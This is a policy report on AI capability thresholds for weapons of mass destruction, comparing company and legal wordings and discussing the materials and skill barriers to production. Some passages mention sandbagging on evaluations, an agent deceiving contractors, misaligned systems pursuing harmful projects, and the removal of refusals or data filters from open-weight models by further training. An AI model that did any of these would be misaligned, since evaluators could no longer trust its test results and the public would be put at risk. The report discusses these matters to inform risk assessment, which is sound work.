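# AI Systems Directing Weapons Production: Chemical, Biological, Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons as a Capability Threshold

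## Weapons, AI systems and the question states face

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company or government commits to act. AI companies and governments have tried to set such thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons. The strictest version concerns an AI system that could direct the production of a weapon without a human expert making the decisions. It would plan the work, instruct people or machines, check the results and correct errors until the weapon worked.

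There is no agreement on where to set the threshold. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review that covers only biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) found that developers and policymakers have no clear and consistently applied boundaries around the AI abilities that create the greatest risk. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but government institutes in the United States and Britain still have teams working on the problem.

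### The weapons

Officials shorten "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" to CBRN. A chemical weapon harms people through the toxicity of a substance, such as chlorine, mustard gas or a nerve agent. The harm is roughly limited to the area the substance reaches. A biological weapon uses a living organism, such as a bacterium or a virus, or a toxin that an organism makes. Illness usually takes hours or days to appear. Some agents pass from person to person, so they can harm many more people than were exposed to the initial release, including people on the attacker's own side.

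A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual example, a "dirty bomb", does this with ordinary explosives. It would probably kill few people through radiation, but it could close part of a city for a long time. A nuclear weapon, which can destroy a city, gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms and, in some designs, also from fusing light ones. It needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make.

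In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are grouped together because a single use can kill a great many people and the attacker cannot easily confine the harm to soldiers. States have also adopted treaties that ban these weapons or restrict who may hold them. But some chemical attacks have killed fewer people than a truck bomb would, and radiological weapons are included more for the disruption they cause than for the deaths. A threshold written for "CBRN weapons" as a whole therefore covers weapons that differ considerably in how hard they are to make and how much harm they cause.

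An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not settled on a treaty definition. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by radio does not fit this description, but one that searches an area and picks its own target does. Unlike the other categories, this one describes how a weapon chooses its target and leaves open what the weapon does on arrival. AI can be the software inside an autonomous weapon or a system that helps somebody build one, and only the second role concerns production.

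### The AI systems and the laboratories

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists listed what the leading systems could do as of May 2026: search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, and help users plan multi-step scientific or operational tasks. The Federation, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, called the systems' performance uneven and dependent on context, and their abilities dual-use, meaning usable for good or harm. A system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make a harmful experiment easier.

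The AI systems at issue include biological foundation models as well as frontier models. Biological foundation models train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary prose, and they predict what a sequence will do or propose new ones. Someone with no knowledge of biology could get little from one directly, but a general-purpose model can operate one for them. This is one reason Chan and colleagues treat the two kinds of model as parts of a single workflow.

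An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal using software tools or machines. Developers build one by surrounding a model with extra software, called scaffolding, that lets it break an objective into steps, use tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Chan and colleagues point out that scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model. A government that tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what the system can do.

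Who holds the model also matters. With a hosted model, the company runs it on its own computers, sees the requests and can close an account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. Open release is common in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, which normally means that the program code is public as well. That percentage is based on at most 57 tools, but the survey also found no link between how easily a tool could be misused and how freely people could get it, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones.

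Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users ask and what the model produces, or restrict access to people it has checked. ("Nuclear safeguards" is an older, separate term for the inspection of nuclear material.) Some of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Evo 2, for example, is a model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is not enough by itself.

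To affect the physical world, an AI system that produces text, code and designs needs either a person to carry out its instructions or a laboratory that accepts them from a computer. In an automated laboratory, robots handle the materials while software sends the instructions and collects the measurements. A cloud laboratory runs experiments, often with automated equipment, for customers who order them remotely. Chan and colleagues describe today's automated laboratories as only partially automating the cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result.

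### From plan to delivery

A weapons programme is easier to discuss as a chain of stages, which serve here only as categories:

- planning, in which somebody chooses a weapon and works out how to get it
- acquisition, in which they obtain the materials, equipment and people
- production, in which they make the agent, the nuclear material or the device
- weaponisation, in which they turn the product into something that works as a weapon
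- delivery, in which they bring it to a target.

Analysts divide the chain differently. Chan and colleagues, writing about biology, go from information gathering and design through procurement, synthesis, testing and scale-up to release, so the production stage described above covers three of their steps. Programmes also revisit earlier stages, since a failure in production sends people back to their plan or to look for different equipment.

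The threshold depends on production. Someone with a plan and all the materials still has to make the weapon, and to work out what went wrong when a step fails. AI can help considerably with planning without removing these difficulties. The evidence that Chan and colleagues reviewed is consistent with this. They found that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that physical execution and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down) remain substantial barriers.

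For the same reason, a striking result at one stage is poor evidence about another. The same review stresses that designing a working protein, producing the sequence of a whole genome, constructing a living organism and giving an organism hazardous properties are separate achievements. It reports that AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria have proved viable in the laboratory, but that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from end to end, with experiments to confirm the result. Its authors do think the barriers to physically producing a design are getting lower.

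### Whom a state worries about

The same AI system means different things in different hands. Four types of actor cover most of what governments discuss.

A lone novice has a motive and an internet connection but no laboratory training. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their own expertise and by the physical work. An AI system able to direct production would make the most difference to the lone novice because it would replace the expert the novice lacks, although it would not supply labour, premises or materials.

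A trained person may get more out of today's models than a novice. Someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and tell good answers from bad ones. Specialists from a neighbouring field can use AI to work in an unfamiliar one, while specialists in the field itself mostly gain speed and breadth. Biosecurity officials worry particularly about trained insiders, who already work in a laboratory and have passed its checks. Safeguards on an AI model do less against insiders because they have legitimate access to much of what an outsider would have to seek.

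A funded group can divide the labour, recruit people with skills it lacks, and buy equipment, so it is better placed than any individual to turn information into practical capacity.

Another state already has specialists, laboratories and data, so AI may add proportionally little. Chan and colleagues warn against taking reassurance from this, because a modest improvement to a strong programme can matter more in absolute terms than a large improvement to a hopeless one. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a state's from 60% to 70%. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the state's by only a sixth, but the state gains ten percentage points and the novice less than one. A state is also the actor least bound by a company's safeguards, since it can run an open-weight model on its own computers or train a new one.

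A statement that a model "could help make a biological weapon" is thus incomplete unless it specifies who would receive the help. Chan and colleagues ask evaluators to report results separately for each group of users, and a government setting a threshold would have to make the same distinction.

### The question, and why it is live

A government has to work out how it would know that an AI system could direct the production of such a weapon, and what would follow if it could. No responsible tester will let a system make a real weapon to see whether it can, so the evidence has to come from harmless substitutes and from judgement about how well those results apply to real weapons. If the system could direct production, its developer might hold it back or tighten its safeguards. A state might demand a review before release, require an export licence, or focus instead on controlling materials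 and laboratories.

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security work in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. A capability threshold measures only the last of these, so a system can cross it while nobody intends harm, and a system below it can still seriously endanger a state with weak defences. The Federation also suggests that policymakers ask whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI, or the AI system itself, and whether evidence will arrive in time to change course. A threshold for independent direction of production falls between the second and third of those actors. Timing is a pressing concern for this threshold because the first proof that a system has crossed it could be an attack.

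On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security service, said in his annual threat update that AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists could develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said AI could give a "capability uplift" to fairly low-skilled attackers unless governments put effective guardrails in place (Egypt Independent, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026). Uplift here means how much AI increases someone's chance of success.

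McCallum added that this had not yet happened, though MI5 has caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods. The best-documented use of AI by terrorist sympathisers is propaganda. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism specialist Farah Pandith welcomed the attention to AI and cited a bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, made by supporters of Islamic State. McCallum's speech is a forecast by an official who sees secret intelligence, and outsiders cannot check it. It also concerns AI helping people with little skill, which is a lower bar than an AI system running production without an expert.

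The government has responded to the forecast with institutions and money. MI5 now houses an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the UK AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, and on other agencies, according to EconoTimes in *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). On 24 October the Cabinet Office announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) observed that leading developers and the risk teams at the British and American AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

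The closest thing to field evidence comes from a company's own records. On 10 September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on misuse of its systems. The headline in The Irish Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), emphasised the blocking, but the word "possible" is important. EconoTimes reports five cases, all involving biological work with potential weapons applications, and notes that Anthropic did not claim that the users meant harm or that an attack was imminent. Requests related to vaccine research and weapons research can look alike, so a company that sees only the requests may be unable to tell which it has stopped.

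## What it means for an AI system to direct production

Independent direction of production means that an AI system plans the work, instructs people or machines, checks the results and corrects errors until a product works, without a human expert making the decisions. This definition is the report's own and has no legal standing. Companies and legislators use other wordings, most of them broader, and some would apply to a system that does much less.

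The product is the output of the production stage, so a system can direct production without choosing a target or delivering the weapon. The phrase "no human expert deciding" means that no person uses expert knowledge of the field to make the choices on which success depends. A system that makes the technical decisions directs production even if people set the goal, pay for the equipment and do all the physical work.

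### Lesser kinds of help

Most of what people now do with AI falls short of this, in one of four ways:

- Giving information. The system answers questions, but the user has to know what to ask, judge the answers and turn them into a plan.
- Tutoring a novice. The system explains, takes follow-up questions and helps when the novice reports a problem. The novice still decides what to try next.
- Planning for an expert. The system drafts a plan and the expert finds the mistakes in it.
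- Running single steps on machines. The system sends instructions to equipment and collects the measurements, while a person decides whether the result is good enough and which step follows.

A modest gain for a skilled team can be more dangerous than a large one for novices, so the list is not ranked by danger. In all four cases, a person has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to do about it, whereas under independent direction the system does both. As a rough test, the system is directing the work if the project would still end in a working product after everyone on it was replaced by careful, willing people who know nothing about the field.

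Error correction is in the definition because long projects usually fail without it. In a hypothetical project with ten steps, all of which must succeed, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the project about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it can also detect and repair 90% of its mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole project about 90% of the time. Systems with and without this ability could get the same score on an exam that only had questions about each step.

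### Five parts of a threshold

Any threshold for help with weapons has five parts: the actor helped, the task, the harm, the baseline and the required reliability. A written threshold may not specify all of them.

The actor can range from a novice to a well-resourced team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for help to novices, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model could cross one of these thresholds and still be well short of the other.

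The task may be making a weapon, using it, or both. OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's also requires help with deployment, so a system that excelled at production but couldn't help with deployment would fit OpenAI's threshold more easily.

AI developers and lawmakers set harm thresholds that differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's framework defines the "severe harm" it addresses as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier model developers, sets its threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A chemical attack that killed sixty people would exceed California's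 figure but fall far below the other two.

OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a date keeps the baseline from rising as AI improves. If developers instead compared each model with whatever else was available at its release, each could look like a small addition to the last, and a long run of small additions might never cross the threshold.

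Reliability is the part that texts most often leave vague. "Significantly help" and "meaningful assistance" do not specify whether one success in twenty attempts is enough. Amazon's February 2025 framework includes the word "reliably" but gives no number. AI companies' safety policies are also vague about risk more generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

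### The wordings compared

The texts differ in age and legal force. Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting it. Both are voluntary, as are the frameworks of Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) and Amazon. SB 53 is binding. Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

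Proposals for international "red lines" have no legal force yet. The Future Society, a non-profit, helped launch a campaign in September 2025 asking governments to agree on enforceable limits to AI. That December it brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss what the limits should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the lines that gained notable support, rather than consensus, in the discussion groups.

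| Text | Actor helped | Task | Harm | Baseline | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | Serious potential for catastrophe | None stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new agent from start to finish | COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 | Can stand in for a world-leading specialist |
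| Anthropic, automated research | Nobody, if automation is full | The work of large, top-tier research teams, including weapons development | Threats to international security or the balance of power | Human research teams | Full automation or dramatic acceleration |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | More frequent terror attacks | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
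| OpenAI, Critical, first test | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Possibly millions of deaths | None stated | "Enable" |
| OpenAI, Critical, second test | Nobody | Full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat | Possibly millions of deaths | None stated | Completes the cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Set CBRN scenarios | Additional expected harm on a "severe" scale | None stated | None stated |
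| Amazon, 2025 | Non-specialists | Produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | None stated | Other public research and tools | "Reliably" |
| California SB 53 | Anyone | Create or release a CBRN weapon | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Leaves out information publicly available elsewhere | "Expert-level" assistance |
| EU code of practice | Malicious actors | Design, develop, acquire or use CBRN weapons | Attacks or accidents | None stated | "Significantly" lower barriers |
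| Red line discussed in London, in The Future Society | Malicious actors | Develop CBRN weapons | None stated | None stated | Any response that can assist |

Nine of the eleven rows describe help to people. The other two can apply to an AI system that acts without them.

The second test in OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closer match to independent direction. A model meets it if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. The test is stricter than independent direction because it excludes cases where a person merely carries out instructions, and it is narrower because it covers only biology. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as "research categories", which it studies but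 has not set thresholds for. Another research category is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions that amounts to a serious attack without human direction.

OpenAI has already applied a similar test to cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company judged that its Astra model met the Critical threshold, which it explained as finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Software gives a model nearly everything it needs for that work, but producing a weapon also takes equipment, materials and usually manual labour, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a model could direct weapons production.

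Anthropic's threshold for automated research lists weapons development among the fields where full automation could threaten international security. But the company currently evaluates its models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to the strengths of today's systems. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Neither condition measures whether a system could run a weapons project. Progress in AI research might give early warning of that ability, but a system could be very good at research on a computer and still be unable to tell why a physical process had failed.

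SB 53 comes close to a legal counterpart. It covers a frontier model that gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and one that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The second category does not include making a weapon, so to be covered, a system that directed production would have to qualify as giving expert-level help or as committing one of the listed acts.

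The CBRN line from the London discussions would forbid responses that can assist malicious actors. This is much stricter than any company's threshold because it sets no minimum level of help and makes no exception for information already in libraries. Read literally, it could bar much ordinary chemistry teaching. It is framed around a person who receives a response, so it applies less clearly to a system that sends instructions straight to a laboratory. Several participants preferred to extend the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons through court rulings rather than negotiate a new treaty that might be weaker. A separate line on autonomous weapons would require meaningful human control over the selection and attack of human targets. It covers the use of weapons but not their production.

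The companies' choice of words now has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Signatories to the EU code must also supply frameworks that meet set criteria. A company that promises to act when its model provides "meaningful" help keeps considerable freedom to decide when that is. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34%. These scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and measure written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

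### Where the wordings came from

The companies began to publish thresholds in late 2023 but explained little about how they had chosen them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, tried to supply the missing reasoning. It started from what Karnofsky called if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if they are not. The capability in such a commitment is a "tripwire".

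In Karnofsky's account, a good tripwire is a capability that AI systems might reach fairly soon and that is connected to a plausible threat of very great damage. He looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. A good tripwire also calls for protections that are hard to put in place, since a developer could adopt easy ones right away, and it is clear enough to design a test around.

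Two of Karnofsky's six tripwires concerned chemical and biological weapons. One was the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The other was the ability to help a state programme of moderate resources field far more damaging weapons than it otherwise could. Both involve helping people, partly because he made the simplifying assumption that future AI would be like a remote worker, able to converse, plan and write code but not to do tasks that require physical presence. He recognised that AI might carry out research by itself in many fields, but he left most of these off the list and used research on AI as the early warning for the rest, much as Anthropic does now.

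Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025. Its current list has no separate threshold for them, although a state programme could fall under the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research.

Karnofsky's most useful idea for independent direction is the "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could in principle run. His example is a model that guides an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. Failing easier tests is good evidence that a model would fail this one, but passing them proves little, because answering questions about weapons is much easier than guiding an amateur to a finished product. A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show this, and Karnofsky argued that developers should then act as if the model had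 the capability.

### Hard cases

The definition includes cases where a novice carries out the system's instructions without understanding them. The novice does the physical work and reports what happens, while the system makes the decisions. The system can only correct an error that the novice notices and describes well enough, so a fair test would use real beginners rather than trained technicians posing as them. Under OpenAI's framework, this case would miss the second Critical test because a human intervenes at every step. It would count as High, the same level as a model that gives a novice meaningful but limited help, even though the system here has replaced the expert entirely.

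An AI agent might divide a project among contractors who do not know its purpose, some of whom may be experts making expert decisions about their own piece. This counts as directing production if the system decides how the pieces fit together, judges the contractors' work and finds another way when something fails. It does not count if one contractor's skill solved the central difficulty, because the system then only managed expertise that the project had hired. A government may reasonably care little about this distinction, since in both cases nobody with the relevant knowledge also knows the purpose, so nobody is in a position to refuse the work or report it. OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy covers something similar, as it includes deceiving people where the task requires it.

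A case in which an expert overrules the system once is harder to classify, because the intervention might have saved the project, made no difference or set it back. To find out which, an evaluator would have to repeat the task without the expert and see how often it still succeeded. An expert's approval of every decision also does not prove that the expert was making the decisions. The Future Society reports that participants in the London discussions raised this problem about military AI, where it is difficult to verify whether a human overseer is exercising judgement or "rubber-stamping" what the system proposes.

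A state programme in which AI manages hundreds of engineers is usually not independent direction. The engineers are experts who make technical choices every day, and the programme would probably continue, more slowly, if somebody switched the system off. It becomes independent direction only if the engineers have stopped using their own judgement and just carry out instructions. But the programme could meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research much earlier, because it is enough for AI to "dramatically accelerate" the research.

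A system that can direct production but refuses to do so has still crossed the threshold, because a capability threshold concerns what a system can do, and refusal is a safeguard. Under its framework, OpenAI first establishes the capability and then assesses whether the protections are sufficient. The separation matters because somebody may find a way round the refusal or, with an open-weight model, remove it by further training. Refusal also makes testing harder, since a model that declines a task may look like one that cannot do it. OpenAI lists a related problem, "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation from how it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI either looks for a testing method that overcomes the problem or assumes a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

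### Whether independence is the right test

The case for the test begins with the scarcity of experts. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons rests on the judgement that this scarcity is currently the main barrier to developing them, with perhaps hundreds of people in the world able to fill the role. Those people can refuse, change their minds or talk to the authorities, and recruiting them risks discovery. Software removes most of these obstacles. Karnofsky looked for threats by asking what would happen if a system had the abilities of a given human expert and could be copied, run at scale and made available to many users. Once a system can make the decisions, the number of possible projects depends on materials, equipment and people willing to do the work.

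Independence also covers cases in which no malicious person is involved. A system might pursue a harmful project because of a fault in its training or a badly specified goal, and thresholds worded around assistance to "malicious actors" do not obviously apply to it. This danger is more speculative than misuse, but OpenAI takes it seriously enough to require a separate report on safeguards against misaligned models when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical capability.

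However, partial help can do great harm long before any AI system can work alone. In another invented example, a group can manage every part of a project except one, where its chance of success is 5%. An AI system that raises this chance to 50% makes the whole project ten times as likely to succeed, but a test for independence would not detect the change because the system has directed nothing. Scientists might be in that group's position. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists, who would not have needed a system that could replace an expert, and the company blocked them.

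A threshold based on independence also doesn't account for how often a system succeeds unless it specifies a success rate. A system that can run a whole project alone but succeeds once in a thousand attempts may be less dangerous than one that makes a competent team much faster. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could also keep a nominal expert in the process and describe the system as relying on human help.

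These objections rule out independence as the only threshold, or as the first one, but it can still be useful. OpenAI's framework shows one way to combine the two approaches. Help to novices triggers safeguards before release, while production without human intervention stops development. To match the danger it is meant to address, the second level's wording would have to include systems that direct people to do the physical work, extend beyond biology, and state a success rate. A lower threshold for help to trained people and organised groups would still have to provide most of the protection, since AI assistance is likely to matter there first.

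## What makes weapons hard to produce: materials, equipment and skill

How much an AI system could achieve by directing production depends on what makes the weapon hard to produce. A system that makes the expert decisions removes much of the difficulty if the work itself is the obstacle, but even excellent instructions are no use to people who can't get the material.

### The main obstacle for each class of weapon

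The main obstacle to producing nuclear weapons is getting fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). Producing either takes an industrial plant that is expensive, hard to hide and a priority for international inspectors. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, produced only enough enriched uranium for one bomb in a year of operation, despite its enormous resources.

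Nuclear programmes also need skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, said in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that Libya and Iraq each bought centrifuges for enriching uranium that later turned up still in their delivery crates. Neither country had people who could use the machines or the industry to make the missing parts. An AI system might have made up for the lack of skilled people, but it would have had to direct a much larger project to make up for the lack of industry.

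A radiological weapon needs no enrichment plant because hospitals, factories and research centres already have radioactive material. The obstacle is access, since states license the stronger sources and require their owners to guard them. A radiological weapon also takes far less technical work than a nuclear weapon, so an AI system that took the place of an expert would help the attacker less.

Chemical weapons require precursors, the chemicals used to make the agent, and governments restrict trade in the most important ones. Making enough agent to kill large numbers of people also differs from making a sample because it involves dangerous work, industrial equipment and purchases that suppliers may notice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raised the difficulty of production when she discussed a well-known experiment in which a drug-design company's AI system proposed tens of thousands of potentially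 toxic molecules. The researchers made none of them, and she pointed out that they did not know whether anyone could.

Skill matters more for biological weapons than for the other classes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, notes that the equipment is common in ordinary laboratories and the starting materials occur in nature. It describes skill in carrying out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls knowledge the only barrier, but a high one, because living organisms are unpredictable and experience with one helps little with the next.

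AI direction can replace skill and some organisation, but it cannot replace material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group's chance of success is its chance of getting the materials multiplied by its chance of doing the work correctly. A group that wants a biological weapon has a 50% chance of getting the materials, a group that wants a nuclear weapon has a 0.1% chance, and each has a 1% chance of doing the work correctly. If an AI system raises the chance of correct work to 50% for both, the biological group's overall chance rises from 0.5% to 25%, and the nuclear group's from 0.001% to 0.05%. Both are fifty times as likely to succeed as before, but the nuclear group's chance can never exceed 0.1%, however good the system becomes. Real cases are less tidy, since a system that organises well might also help with procurement.

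A single threshold for "CBRN weapons", such as Amazon's or California's, therefore means different things for different weapons. A system that crossed it would be an emergency in biology, but it would matter much less to a group that wanted a nuclear weapon and had no fissile material. For a state that already had the material, the system could replace the scarcest resource, which is skilled weapons designers. Dennis reports that American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty such designers at the height of the Cold War.

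### The argument from tacit knowledge

If skill is the main obstacle in biology, much depends on whether an AI system can supply it. Several specialists in the history of weapons programmes doubt that it can. Their case, reduced to its bones, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Production depends on skill that nobody can write down.
2. An AI system conveys only what somebody can write down.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot direct production.

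The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it more cautiously as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier to AI-directed weapons production only if it cannot be written down. If a skill is missing from the manuals only because nobody recorded it there, an AI system might work it out or find it in somebody's notes.

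*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people make to a procedure and could describe if asked. Communal knowledge comes from combining what people in different fields know. The paper predicts that AI assistants will leave the somatic barrier largely untouched but could lower the other two. On this view, the argument that tacit knowledge limits how much AI can help holds only for processes whose success depends on somatic knowledge.

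### The evidence from past programmes

The nuclear evidence comes mainly from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which concludes from the historical record and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

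*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article from the same year, describes how the Soviet Union tried to copy the first American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Several British scientists had worked on the original, but Britain also took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

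Some of the Soviet delay came from having to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. Dennis's example of Livermore, the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened in 1952, has a similar weakness. Livermore had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed, but its designers were also trying out new materials and techniques. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence is strongest for refined weapons, which a terrorist group would not need.

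The Soviet biological programme provides a better test of the first premise. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent it for production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the staff there received a sample and 400 pages of documentation, tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, but production still took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Money, documents and state authority had been available from the start, so the designers' arrival plausibly explains why production eventually succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the three further years to adapting the process to the new site, which means that some of the missing knowledge did not yet exist anywhere and the teams had to discover it by experiment.

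Even eminent scientists needed years to learn biological weapons work. When the Soviet Union founded Vector, a virology centre, it recruited leading virologists who had never worked on weapons. They spent about five years learning the specialised skills, with training from people who already had them. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such teachers at first, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

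These are recollections, and the people who gave them did not all think at first that the work was hard. One Russian scientist told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. Experts may be poor judges of their own skill, which is one reason to expect their written instructions to leave things out.

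Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, worked in secret on both chemical and biological weapons but got much further with the chemical ones. Its biological programme failed for lack of experience, as its members had hardly any relevant training and chose agents they knew little about. In chemistry, the cult had trained people and built its own plant, and it made sarin, a nerve agent. Members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed more than a dozen people, although the plant never achieved the mass production the cult's leaders wanted.

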